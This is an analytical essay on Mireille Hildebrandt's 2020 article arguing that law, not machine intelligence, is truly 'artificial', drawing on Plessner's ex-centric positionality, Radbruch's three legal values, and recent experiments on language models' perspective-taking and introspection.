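# Mireille Hildebrandt's "The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law" (2020)

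## The article, its occasion and Plessner's account of human nature

*The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law* (2020) is a six-page essay by Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who works on the relation between law and computing. It appeared in a special issue of the German Law Journal in January 2020. According to de Witte (2020), in *Volume 21 No. 01*, the editors had asked colleagues in EU law for their view of the main challenges facing the Union in the 2020s. Contributions had to be very short, but contributors could choose their topic, style and argument. Others wrote about refugee law, environmental destruction or party lists that cross national borders. Hildebrandt introduces two German thinkers of the interwar years, the philosopher Helmuth Plessner and the lawyer Gustav Radbruch, whom she considers relevant to the rule of law in an age of machine intelligence.

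Hildebrandt has worked in both law and computer science. According to *Mireille Hildebrandt*, her profile page at the Brussels research group LSTS, she has a research chair in "Interfacing Law and Technology" at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and co-directed the group from 2019 to 2024. Her other chair, at Radboud University in Nijmegen, is among computer scientists in the science faculty. Radboud University's *M. Hildebrandt (Mireille)* now lists her as professor emeritus.

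Hildebrandt uses "artificial" to describe what human beings make and then have to live by, such as languages and institutions, rather than in the common sense of an imitation of something natural. Her thesis is that human intelligence is fundamentally artificial in this sense, while what is usually called AI is merely automated. The essay begins its argument with Plessner's account of human nature. It then contrasts human agency with machinic agency, a machine's ability to perceive its environment as data and to act on it. Next it discusses law, which Hildebrandt, drawing on Radbruch, describes as a human artefact whose goals can conflict. It ends with the European legislator, who in her view can regulate AI well only by keeping in mind the difference between people and machines.

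The essay is about positive law under the rule of law. Hildebrandt's research project on computational law, COHUBICOL, has since published working definitions of both terms. COHUBICOL's *Positive Law* defines positive law as the whole body of legal norms in force in a given jurisdiction. Its *Rule of Law* defines the rule of law as the system of checks and balances within a state that prevents anyone from exercising public power arbitrarily. Despite its title, the essay mentions no EU statute, not even the General Data Protection Regulation, and the AI Act did not yet exist.

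### Plants, animals and people

Plessner (1892–1985) studied medicine, zoology and philosophy, and he drew on all three in his main work, *Levels of Organic Life and the Human*. It came out in 1928, a year after Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*, and for decades hardly anyone read it. In *Artificial by Nature*, his introduction to an edited volume on Plessner, the Dutch philosopher Jos de Mul (2014) attributes this partly to the book's difficult German and partly to politics, since the National Socialists dismissed Plessner in 1933 because of his Jewish ancestry and he had to rebuild his career in the Netherlands. An English translation appeared only in 2019, and its publication was the occasion for Hildebrandt's article.

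The book starts from the difference between a contour and a boundary. A stone has a contour, the line where the stone stops and the air begins, which belongs to neither. A cell has a boundary, its membrane, which is part of the cell. The cell builds and repairs the membrane and lets substances pass through it in both directions. According to *Ideas*, a summary by the Helmuth Plessner Gesellschaft, the society devoted to his work, a thing becomes a living thing by taking up a relationship to its own boundary, which opens it both to what lies outside it and to what lies inside. Plessner calls this relationship "positionality", and he distinguishes plants, animals and human beings by the form it takes in each.

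A plant interacts with its surroundings on all sides, without a centre. Hildebrandt (2014) had already discussed this part of Plessner's work in *Eccentric Positionality as a Precondition for the Criminal Liability of Artificial Life Forms*, a chapter for de Mul's volume that asks whether such life forms could ever be liable. The chapter reports that Plessner calls plants "dividuals" because no central organ binds their parts into one individual. It is hard even to speak of a plant's actions, since no central point mediates between what it senses and how it moves or grows.

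Animals have such a centre. The central nervous system gathers perception and movement into one self that faces its environment, learns from experience and anticipates what comes next. This centre lets an animal relate to its body in two ways, which German distinguishes as *Leib* and *Körper*. *Leib* is the body one is, the living centre from which one perceives and acts. *Körper* is the body one has, a thing with a weight and a position. Someone reaching for a cup experiences the arm as part of themselves, but if they break it and look at the X-ray, they see an object with a crack in it.

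On Hildebrandt's reading, animals also have both sides of this relation but are not aware of the distance between them. An animal lives out of its centre and stays within the here and now. She writes that it may be sad but cannot reflect on its sadness. She qualifies this in a footnote, where she says that dogs and cats clearly seem able to miss an absent companion, but in her view they cannot make the loss a subject of reflection. Researchers now generally credit apes, elephants and dolphins with some self-awareness, so the line between the levels probably does not fall exactly between humans and other animals, where Plessner drew it.

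Human beings have a centre, as animals do, but they also have a relation to it. They live, experience their lives, and experience themselves doing so. Plessner calls this ex-centric positionality, the human capacity to look at oneself from outside, as others do. (De Mul and others spell it "eccentric", but it does not refer to odd behaviour.) A person is therefore a body, is inside that body as an inner life, and is also outside it, at the point from which both can be seen. Plessner wrote against Descartes's division of the world into thinking and extended substances. For him, the outside point is a relation that a living body has to itself, not a separate mind, and it has no location of its own.

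### Three worlds and three perspectives

Plessner argues that because people stand in this threefold relation to themselves, they live in three worlds. The outer world consists of things, including one's own body. The inner world consists of thoughts and feelings, which a person partly produces and partly undergoes. The shared world (*Mitwelt*) consists of language, customs and institutions. Individuals help to create it as an "I", and it forms and supports them as members of a "we". In 2014 Hildebrandt mostly kept the German word, explaining that its literal translation is "with-world" and that "shared world" means something slightly different. By 2020 she was using "shared world", the term in the new translation, and much of her argument about law depends on this concept.

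Hildebrandt adds a vocabulary of grammatical persons to these worlds. Suppose a woman arrives late at a meeting. She feels rushed and embarrassed, which is her first-person perspective. She takes the second-person perspective, that of the people she addresses, when she realises that her colleagues may take her lateness for indifference and apologises before anybody has spoken. She can also take the third-person perspective and describe the scene as a stranger would, as a woman coming through a door at ten past nine. *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law* treats the self as a first-person perspective that depends on the ability to take the other two, not as a substance that exists before any contact with others. A footnote names others who reached similar conclusions by different routes, among them the American social psychologist George Herbert Mead and the French philosopher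 Paul Ricoeur, so this part of the argument does not depend on Plessner alone.

Hildebrandt's clearest account of how a person comes to have such a self is in her 2014 chapter, where she imagines teaching an infant the personal pronouns. She points at the child and tells her that "you" are Charlotte, then points at herself and says that "I" am Mireille. The child imitates her, pointing to herself and saying "you Charlotte", then pointing to the adult and saying "I Mireille". Correcting her does not help, because each correction raises the same problem. Then one day Charlotte grasps that she is "you" for the other person and "I" for herself. Unlike names, "I" and "you" refer to different people depending on who is speaking, so nobody can use them properly without briefly seeing herself from the other person's position. Hildebrandt regards Charlotte's realization as the birth of ex-centric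 positionality.

It gives rise to what she calls double anticipation, in which people anticipate both what others expect of them and how others will interpret what they do. Criminal law presupposes both, which is why the example appears in a chapter on liability. When we blame someone, we assume that they could have foreseen how others would interpret their act.

Hildebrandt goes further and holds that only the use of language makes the ex-centric position possible. The infant example illustrates this claim but does not quite establish it, since one could also argue that a child must already have some inkling of another's point of view to solve the pronoun puzzle. De Mul derives the ex-centric position from the body's relation to its own centre, without mentioning language. Plessner himself, as the Helmuth Plessner Gesellschaft points out, wrote a book on laughing and crying, in which the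 body takes over when a person has no answer left. He considered them as essential to human life as speech. Much of the emphasis on language is Hildebrandt's own, and it suits a lawyer, who works with words.

### The three anthropological laws

Plessner derives three laws from the ex-centric position and names the closing sections of his book after them. "Law" here means something that holds for any being organised this way.

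Plessner's first law, natural artificiality, matters most for Hildebrandt's title. An animal fits its surroundings, but a being that looks at itself from outside has no such fixed place, a condition Plessner calls "constitutive homelessness". People have to make the conditions they live by, and it is their nature to do so. Clothes, for example, keep out the cold, but people also dress in warm rooms and hot summers, and others can tell from what they wear whether they have come to a funeral or to the beach. De Mul stresses that culture and technology are only secondarily tools of survival, and that a human life without them would not be a human life.

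Under the law of mediated immediacy, people have direct contact with the world only through something in between. A listener who hears a friend talk in their common mother tongue hears what the friend means, without first noticing sounds and then decoding them. The contact feels immediate, but it depends on the language. Hildebrandt concludes that no one has unmediated access to the outer world, to the shared world or even to their own inner life. De Mul infers that whatever people make gains some independence from them, which bears on any hope of controlling technology. Speakers created their language, but no single speaker can change what a word means by deciding to, and inventions likewise have effects that their inventors did not intend.

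The two interpreters disagree about the law of the utopian standpoint. De Mul reads it as a law about longing. People are homeless by nature and want what they must by definition do without, which Plessner lists as "safety, reconciliation with fate, understanding reality, a native soil". Religion used to promise these things, and for many people technology now does. A couple might, for example, be sure that life will settle down once they move to the country, then find after the move that they are still restless. De Mul thinks that no such promise can be kept and that attempts to build a paradise often produce the opposite.

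Hildebrandt takes the same law to describe an observer's position. "Utopia" comes from the Greek for "no place", and a person who looks at herself as anyone might is, in a way, looking from nowhere in particular. Someone who writes an angry message and imagines, before sending it, how it will read next week has taken up this position. In the 2014 chapter Hildebrandt connects it with foresight, since an observer can look back on her action from an imagined future and choose differently. She adds that the third-person view depends on the first- and second-person perspectives and cannot replace them, a restriction that becomes important later in the essay.

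De Mul's reading seems closer to the text. Plessner's section heading in *Levels of Organic Life and the Human*, "Nullity and Transcendence", suggests a being confronted with its own groundlessness more than an observer. Still, the two readings describe a cause and its effect, because only a being that can see its life from outside can find that life groundless and long for firmer footing. Hildebrandt keeps this longing but places it elsewhere in her argument.

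In Hildebrandt's account, the self never coincides with itself. Each person is always also the one looking at themselves, which leaves a gap that nothing can close. Hildebrandt calls this gap a feature that some mistake for a bug. It produces misunderstandings, some of them productive, because a person who does not fully know what she meant can discover something better in how another person understood it. It also lets people imagine institutions that do not yet exist and then make them solid enough to rely on. But the gap also creates uncertainty that no one can resolve, and the resulting fear and anxiety invite "false promises about a safe and simple life". Hildebrandt sees the longing de Mul describes at work in populism and fake news, which she calls attempts to deny the gap. She cites no evidence for this last step, and populism has other possible causes, including economic ones. Her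 account is a plausible diagnosis of why simple promises appeal, but to explain particular political movements it would need support that a six-page essay could hardly supply.

### Is the human level the last one?

De Mul admires Plessner but seriously objects to his claim that no higher level could follow the ex-centric position. Plessner argued that a living thing that can already step back from itself has no further point to step back to. De Mul finds this surprising from a trained biologist, since life has evolved for some four billion years and there is no reason to suppose that it reached completion with *Homo sapiens*. He considers the argument human-centred, and it seems to him to owe more to German Idealism, with its closed sequences of stages, than to anything known about organisms. He thinks only experience of future life forms, organic or artificial, could decide whether there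 are further levels.

The objection rests on a criticism of Plessner's method that de Mul takes from Lolle Nauta, a student of Plessner's and later his successor in Groningen. Plessner compares the forms of life as if at a single moment and leaves out how they came about. His scheme therefore has little room for the possibility that history or technology might change the human position itself.

In his closing chapter in the same volume, de Mul uses telepresence as the test case. An operator wears equipment that lets her see and hear through a distant robot and move its limbs. Her sense of touch and posture stays in her own body, while her sight and hearing are centred in the robot. She has two centres of experience and stands outside both. De Mul calls this "poly(ec)centric" and regards it as a first sign of something beyond Plessner's last level.

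This may not be a higher level. The operator has gained a second centre, but she relates to her centres in the same way as before. She knows that she is looking through a robot, and can wonder how she looks to the people in its room. In the same volume, the German sociologist Dierk Spreen (2014) argues similarly in *Not Terminated* that technically altered people remain human in Plessner's sense. Plessner's remark that being human is not tied to one bodily shape supports this view. Even if de Mul's example fails, he is still right that being unable to picture a higher level does not prove it impossible.

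De Mul still thinks Plessner's vocabulary describes technological change unusually well, including change that Plessner's own scheme rules out. If people are artificial by nature, then implants and genetic engineering are no more unnatural than spectacles or writing, and objections to them will have to rest on other grounds. The law of mediated immediacy gives us reason to expect that such technologies will escape their makers' control, and the law of the utopian standpoint that they will disappoint anyone who hopes they will bring contentment. Plessner himself had begun to adjust his account, conceding in a foreword to a later edition of his book that regulation, control and memory, long regarded as secrets of living matter, were no longer unique to it now that cybernetics could model them.

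Hildebrandt's argument depends less on the quarrel than one might fear. She needs the difference between having a centre and standing in a relation to it, and that difference can be real even if the human level is not the last. She also does not reserve the ex-centric position for organisms. In 2014 she doubted that Plessner would have ruled it out for non-biological life forms, provided they had conscious self-awareness. Her 2020 claim concerns "current machine intelligence", and it has to rest on how such machines work.

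## Why Hildebrandt calls machine intelligence automated, not artificial

Hildebrandt considers "AI" a vague term whose meaning even experts dispute. She prefers to speak of automated inference, in which a machine derives outputs from data by running code. She does not see such machines as inert tools, however. *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law* deliberately defines agency broadly, as the ability to perceive an environment in terms of possible actions and to act on that environment. This definition requires neither intentions nor consciousness.

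A thermostat is an agent in the minimal sense. It registers the temperature only as above or below a threshold, because it needs no more than that to switch the heating on or off. A plant that turns towards the light is also an agent in this sense, though it has no nervous system and doesn't deliberate. Hildebrandt notes that in systems theory and robotics, an agent must usually also be able to reconfigure itself, using continuous feedback, to reach set goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that redraws its map after someone moves the sofa does this in a modest way, though its owner still sets the goal of a clean floor. Human beings can set their own goals, both as an "I", as when a woman decides to learn the cello, and as a "we", as when a town decides to build a concert hall.

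Hildebrandt gives two reasons for attributing agency to machines. First, many systems already adapt to data about people's behaviour in order to change that behaviour, and people who ignore this are easier to manipulate. Second, a broad concept of agency makes it possible to compare different kinds. A machine, like a dog, may anticipate people and learn how to affect them without having the human kind of agency.

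### Learning from data

Hildebrandt calls the agency of these machines data-driven and code-driven. It is data-driven because the machines perceive their environment only as data. For example, a machine receives a series of numbers from a microphone where a person would hear a neighbour playing the piano. The agency is code-driven because data yield no inference until a program processes them.

In machine learning, a program searches for a target function, the mathematical relation that supposedly underlies the regularities in the data. The candidate functions available to it make up the hypothesis space. An objective function scores how closely each candidate approximates the target, and training either minimises the error or maximises the likelihood.

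Suppose an office canteen wants to predict its lunch sales from the number of staff who come in (the figures here are invented). On three past days, 100, 200 and 300 people came in and bought 52, 99 and 150 lunches. The hypothesis space contains every rule of the form "lunches = *w* × staff", and the objective function is the average squared error. If *w* is 0.4, the rule predicts 40, 80 and 120 lunches, and the error is about 468. If *w* is 0.5, it predicts 50, 100 and 150, and the error is about 1.7, the lowest possible in this space. Then a bakery opens across the road. The next day 200 people come in and buy 60 lunches, but the model predicts 100. It still fits the three past days as well as before, but the bakery's opening could not have been predicted from those days' figures.

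Hildebrandt concludes more generally that nobody can train an algorithm on future data, so nobody can be certain of having approximated the target function well enough. A cook who always prepared lunch for half the staff would have made the same mistake, but she might also have passed the bakery on her way to work and wondered how her colleagues would like it.

The same three terms describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots, although Hildebrandt wrote before most people had heard of them. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates their training with the phrase "Elephants don't play". The network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start with random values, so it might at first give "purple" the highest probability as the next word. Training compares this prediction with the actual next word, "chess", and changes every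 parameter slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the model writes fluent text. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings, which adds the objective of producing answers that people rate highly.

### The argument and its premises

Hildebrandt argues that machines perceive only data and only execute code. They build on the human ability to take a third-person perspective, but cannot take a first- or second-person perspective themselves. They therefore cannot take an ex-centric position, looking at themselves from outside as others do, so she calls their intelligence merely automated. She accepts that programs may rewrite themselves or build other programs, with results that nobody foresaw, but she says the machine is even then "still merely executing code".

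Machines perceive only data, but they differ less from people in this respect than it seems. The eye turns light into nerve impulses, which are all the brain receives from it. Saying that people see colours while machines receive numbers compares a person's experience with a machine's wiring. Hildebrandt makes a stronger point when she adds that language and interpretation always mediate human perception. Yet developers train language models mainly on language. The models lack the rest of the life in which people use words. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. It also reports other researchers' conclusion that we should expect a language model to express an understanding of other minds differently from people.

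The premise that a computer only executes code describes it at too low a level to show whether it has an ex-centric position. Similarly, when a judge hears a witness, her neurons are only firing and obeying physical laws, but that doesn't tell us whether she understood the witness. Hildebrandt applies "only executing code" even to programs that rewrite themselves, so the phrase covers anything a computer could do. It therefore can't distinguish a computer that has an ex-centric position from one that lacks it, and using it to deny computers that position assumes the conclusion.

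The premise is more convincing as a claim about who makes the rules. Hildebrandt's 2014 chapter borrows the AI researcher Luc Steels's distinction between automatic systems, which regulate themselves by rules that others have made, and autonomous systems, which also make the rules. Developers choose what a language model learns to optimise, so on this account it is automatic. This does distinguish it from people, though probably only by degree, since nobody chooses their innate drives or the upbringing that forms their first goals.

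### A more open view in 2014

Hildebrandt was less categorical in 2014, when writing about artificial life forms that did not yet exist. She thought it not altogether improbable that a self might emerge in computing systems that configure, maintain and repair themselves, because such a system has to define itself and maintain its own borders. She also did not reserve the ex-centric position for organisms, though she thought Plessner would have required conscious self-awareness and not just suitable behaviour.

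To find out, she proposed an experiment based on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Hildebrandt suggested treating artificial life forms this way to see whether they meet the expectations we have of someone with a mind of her own. She admitted that she was creatively misreading Dennett, who sees no point in asking whether a system "really" has beliefs once the stance lets us predict its behaviour.

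Hildebrandt goes further in a footnote in the chapter, on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Hildebrandt suggests that a machine that convinced a Chinese speaker over an extended period might in fact have become able to give the words meaning, though its meanings would differ from ours because its body and history differ. This is hard to reconcile with her claim in 2020 that machine intelligence rests on mathematics and not on meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros add a reason to distrust Searle's example. They estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs about 350 trillion operations to summarise a short essay, which would take one person with pen and paper some 500 million years. Intuitions about a person following a rulebook may not hold at that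 scale.

The chapter's main subject is criminal liability, for which Hildebrandt sets four conditions. The artificial life form must be identifiable as a unity of perception and action. The harm or danger must be attributable to something it did, and it must have been able to foresee that harm or danger. It must also be capable of double anticipation, meaning it can anticipate how others will interpret its behaviour. The unity condition is hard to apply to a language model, because the model may run in thousands of copies at once and it is unclear whether the defendant would be a single conversation, the model or the whole service.

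A machine that met all four conditions would still have to be able to defend itself in a fair trial. Following Hegel, Hildebrandt distinguishes punishing a person from training a dog. Punishment expresses censure, and the accused can dispute both what the norm means and what happened. In a democracy, those subject to criminal punishment also have a say in what counts as a crime, so a liable machine would be entitled to vote. On her view, anyone who thinks it absurd to let a chatbot vote therefore has a reason not to prosecute one.

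### Tests of perspective-taking and self-report

Researchers have since run experiments close to the one Hildebrandt had in mind. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models and people play two games that reward a player for anticipating what an opponent expects. In one game, the player was an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decided whether to inspect. The program adapted to what the player expected of it, so playing well meant considering how one's choices would influence it. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round, significantly less than the 67 human players. When the researchers prompted it to predict the employer's choice first, its average rose to 27.8, which did not differ significantly from the human result.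 The newer GPT-5 averaged 26.6 without that prompt, which also did not differ significantly from the human result. GPT-5 also played a version of rock-paper-scissors against three opponents of increasing sophistication. It adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each one and outperformed the 184 people who played.

These results are evidence against any unqualified claim that machines cannot take account of how others see them. But a player can win by predicting the opponent's next move. The games do not measure whether the player also cares what others think of it, as a woman who apologises for arriving late may care what her colleagues think of her.

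Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can tell belief from knowledge and fact. According to the project's results page, the models scored 80.7 per cent on questions about what a third person believes, but only 54.4 per cent when the user spoke of their own beliefs. They did particularly badly at acknowledging false beliefs. A later version of the study put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Science Media Centre Spain's article on the published paper reports that even the newest models had difficulty with sentences beginning "I believe that", although they were more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether a statement was true. One would expect this if machine learning builds on a third-person perspective, as Hildebrandt holds, but it may have a simpler cause, such as training that rewards a model for correcting errors.

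An ex-centric position also requires a relation to oneself, for which the evidence is weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer, can report on their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) that a word such as "dust" produces, and subtracted the average for other words to isolate a pattern specific to dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the intrusion before mentioning the word and named the concept correctly. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and in 100 control trials without an injection it never claimed to notice one.

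Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. They repeated the test on openly available models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, frequently reported these prompts as injected thoughts too. When "manipulated text" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The reports may therefore reflect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could also detect interference, though it would have no more self-knowledge than Hildebrandt's thermostat. They had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested,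 so their result weakens the interpretation of Lindsey's experiment but does not refute it.

A more recent experiment found a similar gap between having a state and reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. They could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, it rarely reported the state more often than matched controls did, and then by at most 2.2 percentage points.

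Experiments thus give Hildebrandt's verdict on current machines some support on self-awareness and less on anticipating others. These experiments could have turned out differently, and may do so with later models. The fact that the models execute code does not itself support her verdict.

### Would passing the tests be enough?

Functionalists define mental states by the role they play between inputs, outputs and other states, so they would have little reason to deny a mind to a future model that passed every such test. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models are well able to draw inferences from representations of the world, as a person does who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. They also concede that a functionalist can comfortably call these models agents.

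They reject functionalism themselves, in favour of theories that tie the mind to a living body. An organism continually produces itself through its own activity, and it has needs by which things can go well or badly for it. A language model is not the product of what it does and generates no norms or goals of its own. It also does not fully initiate its interactions, since it waits for a prompt. They call it a "library-that-talks". Developers can connect a model to an external memory and let it plan and carry out long tasks, but this weakens the point about prompts more than the points about self-production and norms. Their argument supports Hildebrandt's conclusion better than her own does, and it is close to Plessner's view that a living thing maintains its own boundary. But it assumes that only something like an organism can have a perspective, which a functionalist will not accept.

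The dispute about whether models understand language is similar. The German philosopher Sybille Krämer thinks they do not, but in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* she also observes that people often work with symbols without interpreting them. A child can do long multiplication correctly by following rules for moving digits, without thinking about what the numbers stand for. Hildebrandt's contrast between meaning and mathematics therefore also exists within human thinking, though the child can stop and ask what the calculation is for.

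By contrast, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that language models genuinely produce language because they combine representations into a coherent whole. Durt and Krämer summarise her view in *Introduction*. The unity she attributes to a model is that of a structure, not a self, so even if she is right about language, a model could lack the relation to itself that Plessner had in mind.

### Do trained systems only repeat the past?

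In a later Radboud University interview about computers in legal practice, *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, Hildebrandt makes the broader claim that AI systems "lag behind by definition" because "they are trained to repeat the past".

Taken literally, this is wrong about mathematics. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a system built by DeepMind, found new ways of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For several matrix sizes, these methods need fewer multiplications than any known before. A system that could only repeat what people had already worked out would not have found them. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with newly set problems. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

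A program trained on old material can produce new proofs partly because the rules for a valid proof stay the same during the search, so it can try steps that nobody has taken and check each one. Developers can use the same kind of feedback in training. Barandiaran and Almendros describe methods in which a model writes its own chains of reasoning and a second model rewards the good steps, so the first model learns from attempts that are not in any existing text.

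The canteen had a different problem, because the relation it was trying to predict changed when the bakery opened. Social meaning changes in this way too. When people first answered messages with a thumbs-up, it was unclear whether the sign meant "I agree" or only "I have read this". A model trained at the time could have listed both readings, but no proof checker could have determined which would prevail, because that depended on how people went on to use the sign. Hildebrandt's remark holds for this kind of change, which she has in mind when she warns that such systems could fossilise the law. More frequent training would shorten the delay in catching up with new usage but not remove it. People could not have known in advance which reading would prevail either, but they settled it by using the sign and responding to each other's use of it. People who now write their messages with a language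 model bring its phrasing into the same process, so its output can influence changes in usage that the model could not have predicted.

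## Why she calls law an artificial intelligence

The thumbs-up got its meaning from people using it and responding to one another. Hildebrandt thinks marriage, money and the state also depend on language. There would be no married couples if nobody recognised marriage, whereas a tree would exist even if nobody talked about it. Philosophers call the tree's existence a brute fact and a marriage an institutional fact.

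Hildebrandt uses a wedding to show how words create institutional facts. When a civil servant declares two people husband and wife, the declaration creates the marriage rather than describing one that already exists. The British philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances speech acts. Hildebrandt speaks of their performative effect, the effect that words have because they count as an act. The same words do not create a marriage if an actor says them on stage or if the groom already has a wife.

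In *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law*, Hildebrandt extends the point to everyday words such as "bread" and "home". What counts as a home depends on how people use the word, and that can change, for example if more people start living on boats. She calls law artificial because people make it out of language and then have to live by it, and intelligent because it lets a society settle what people may expect of each other and still revise those expectations later.

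### Punishable, not punished

When someone buys a bicycle, the seller has to hand it over and the buyer has to pay. Hildebrandt (2020) explains in *Code-Driven Law* that these obligations are the legal effect of the sale. The handover and the payment are separate from that effect, and either may fail to happen.

In her central example, from criminal law, stealing a bicycle makes the thief punishable but does not cause his punishment. He remains punishable even if nobody catches him. The state may now lawfully use force against him, but only if it meets conditions such as a fair trial. Punishability therefore serves the policy of reducing crime while protecting people from arbitrary state violence.

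COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* calls being punishable an institutional fact and being punished a brute fact. This distinction is slightly too neat, because only a court's judgment, which is also an institutional fact, distinguishes a prison sentence from a kidnapping. But between the offence and the punishment, the accused can dispute what happened and what the law means. The driver of a car that cannot exceed the speed limit has no such opportunity. COHUBICOL cites the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who regards a law that nobody can disobey as discipline, management or administration, and takes the same view of norms that nobody can contest in court.

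Hildebrandt traces this room for argument to writing. A speaker can correct a listener who misunderstands, but a legislature cannot correct everyone who reads its statutes, perhaps decades later. The printing press increased the distance between lawmakers and readers. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt argues that readers of printed law have to interpret it and will sometimes disagree, so somebody has to settle the meaning. Under the rule of law, an independent court does this and must give reasons. She claims only that printing made the rule of law possible, not that it caused it. On her account, the ambiguity of text-driven law is useful because it lets courts adapt old words to new circumstances.

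### Radbruch's three values

Gustav Radbruch (1878–1949) was a law professor who served as minister of justice in the Weimar Republic. In his *Legal Philosophy* of 1932, he named three values that law must serve: justice, legal certainty and *Zweckmäßigkeit*, or fitness for a purpose, which Hildebrandt translates as instrumentality. She calls them antinomian because law needs all three, but they can conflict in a given case.

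Legal certainty means that people can foresee the legal consequences of what they do. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, Hildebrandt adds that they must be able to contest how others interpret the law. Justice means equality. Courts should treat like cases alike and keep punishment proportionate to the crime and compensation to the damage. Instrumentality means that law serves goals set by a democratic legislator, such as better healthcare or less crime. These values often support one another. For example, if courts treat like cases alike, people can predict how a court will treat theirs.

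Legal certainty, instrumentality and justice can also conflict. In an invented example, a statute from the 1990s caps compensation for pain and suffering after a road accident at €250,000. The legislature wanted to keep car insurance affordable while still paying victims a meaningful sum. Prices have doubled since, but nobody has updated the cap. A cyclist now loses both legs, and the court values her suffering at €800,000. Legal certainty favours €250,000, because the text is clear and insurers have relied on it. Instrumentality might favour €500,000, which is the sum the legislature intended, adjusted for inflation. Justice requires proportional compensation, which would be €800,000, but it also requires equal treatment, and last year a man with the same injuries received €250,000. The judge has no formula for how much certainty to give up for how much justice. She has to decide and give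 reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal.

Judges do sometimes depart from a cap on compensation. Klerman and Spamann (2021), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case, and many awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit. The judges may have put justice before certainty, or they may simply have favoured whoever was suing. The researchers' own summary, reproduced by Lutzi (2023) in a post also titled *Law Matters*, mentions some bias towards plaintiffs.

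Hildebrandt argues that law needs all three values by considering what would be left without each. Without legal certainty, outcomes would depend on the ethical views of whoever is in power, or the government would rule arbitrarily by means of law, with no independent court to check it. Without instrumentality, law would become morality, and policymakers would have to pursue their goals by other means, such as techno-regulation, which builds rules into technology. Without justice, law would become either legalism, which applies rules rigidly however unfair the result, or rule by the whims of the powerful.

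In *Code-Driven Law* she argues that always putting certainty first results in legalism, justice in natural law, and instrumentality in politics. She adds that legalism doesn't even provide certainty, because unexpected events can make the clearest rule uncertain, as inflation does in the cyclist's case. This is a good argument against giving any value permanent priority, but it doesn't show that law has exactly three values. "Collapse" also seems too strong a word for a legal system that merely serves one of them badly.

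### Can a machine institute law?

Drawing on Radbruch, Hildebrandt argues that law's values conflict and that nobody can reconcile them permanently without destroying what makes law worth having. She writes that this "accords with" Plessner's ex-centric positionality, the human capacity to look at oneself from outside, because both leave human action open. Human intelligence thrives on this openness, so in her view machines can simulate it but not institute it.

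Most of the argument is an analogy, as the phrase "accords with" suggests. People capable of looking at themselves from outside have also lived under tyrants who cared only about order. Conflicting goals are also not unique to people. A program that plans delivery routes may have to trade speed against fuel use, with no route that is best for both.

*Code-Driven Law* derives legal certainty and contestability from Plessner's view of human nature. It starts from double anticipation, in which each person tries to foresee the other's interpretation. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann argued that the resulting uncertainty makes people need stable institutions. Law stabilises their expectations, but because it consists of language, those expectations remain open to dispute. The derivation does not extend to equality or democratically chosen goals, which need a separate justification.

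The conclusion about machines also assumes that only a being with an ex-centric position can institute anything. Hildebrandt's own wedding example counts against this. A registrar whose mind is elsewhere marries the couple just as effectively as one who is deeply moved, because the effect depends on her office and not on her inner life. A legislature could give a machine such an office. COHUBICOL itself accepts that a legislature or court could make AI systems legal persons, as has happened with corporations, though humans would have to represent them.

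Legislatures already attach legal effect to what machines do. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue fully automated decisions if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A statute could similarly make a speeding fine due when a camera system identifies the car and posts the notice, even if no official has looked at the case.

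Hildebrandt addresses this possibility in a 2023 position paper, *Legal Technologies and the Rule of Law*, which defines computational law as law that attributes legal effect to a computer system's output. She thus accepts that it can exist, and she guesses that China has invested in it, but she denies that it has a future in constitutional democracies. She argues that the gap between a rule and its application protects people there, because an independent court decides how to bridge it. If a program applies the government's reading automatically, the government becomes judge in its own case.

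This claim is easier to defend than the 2020 one, but it concerns what democracies should allow rather than what machines can do. It also needs an exception for decisions such as the speeding fine. If the driver can challenge the fine in a court that examines it properly, the machine's decision has legal effect but isn't final. The German statute comes close to this limit because it excludes decisions that call for discretion.

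Hildebrandt's 2020 claim may be about the practice of law as a whole rather than single decisions. A system can issue valid fines without taking part in the argument over what fines are for. On her view, if machines alone passed statutes and applied them to one another, they would produce outputs but have no shared world in which those outputs counted as law. But this again assumes that machines lack an ex-centric position, which she has to establish on grounds other than the fact that they execute code.

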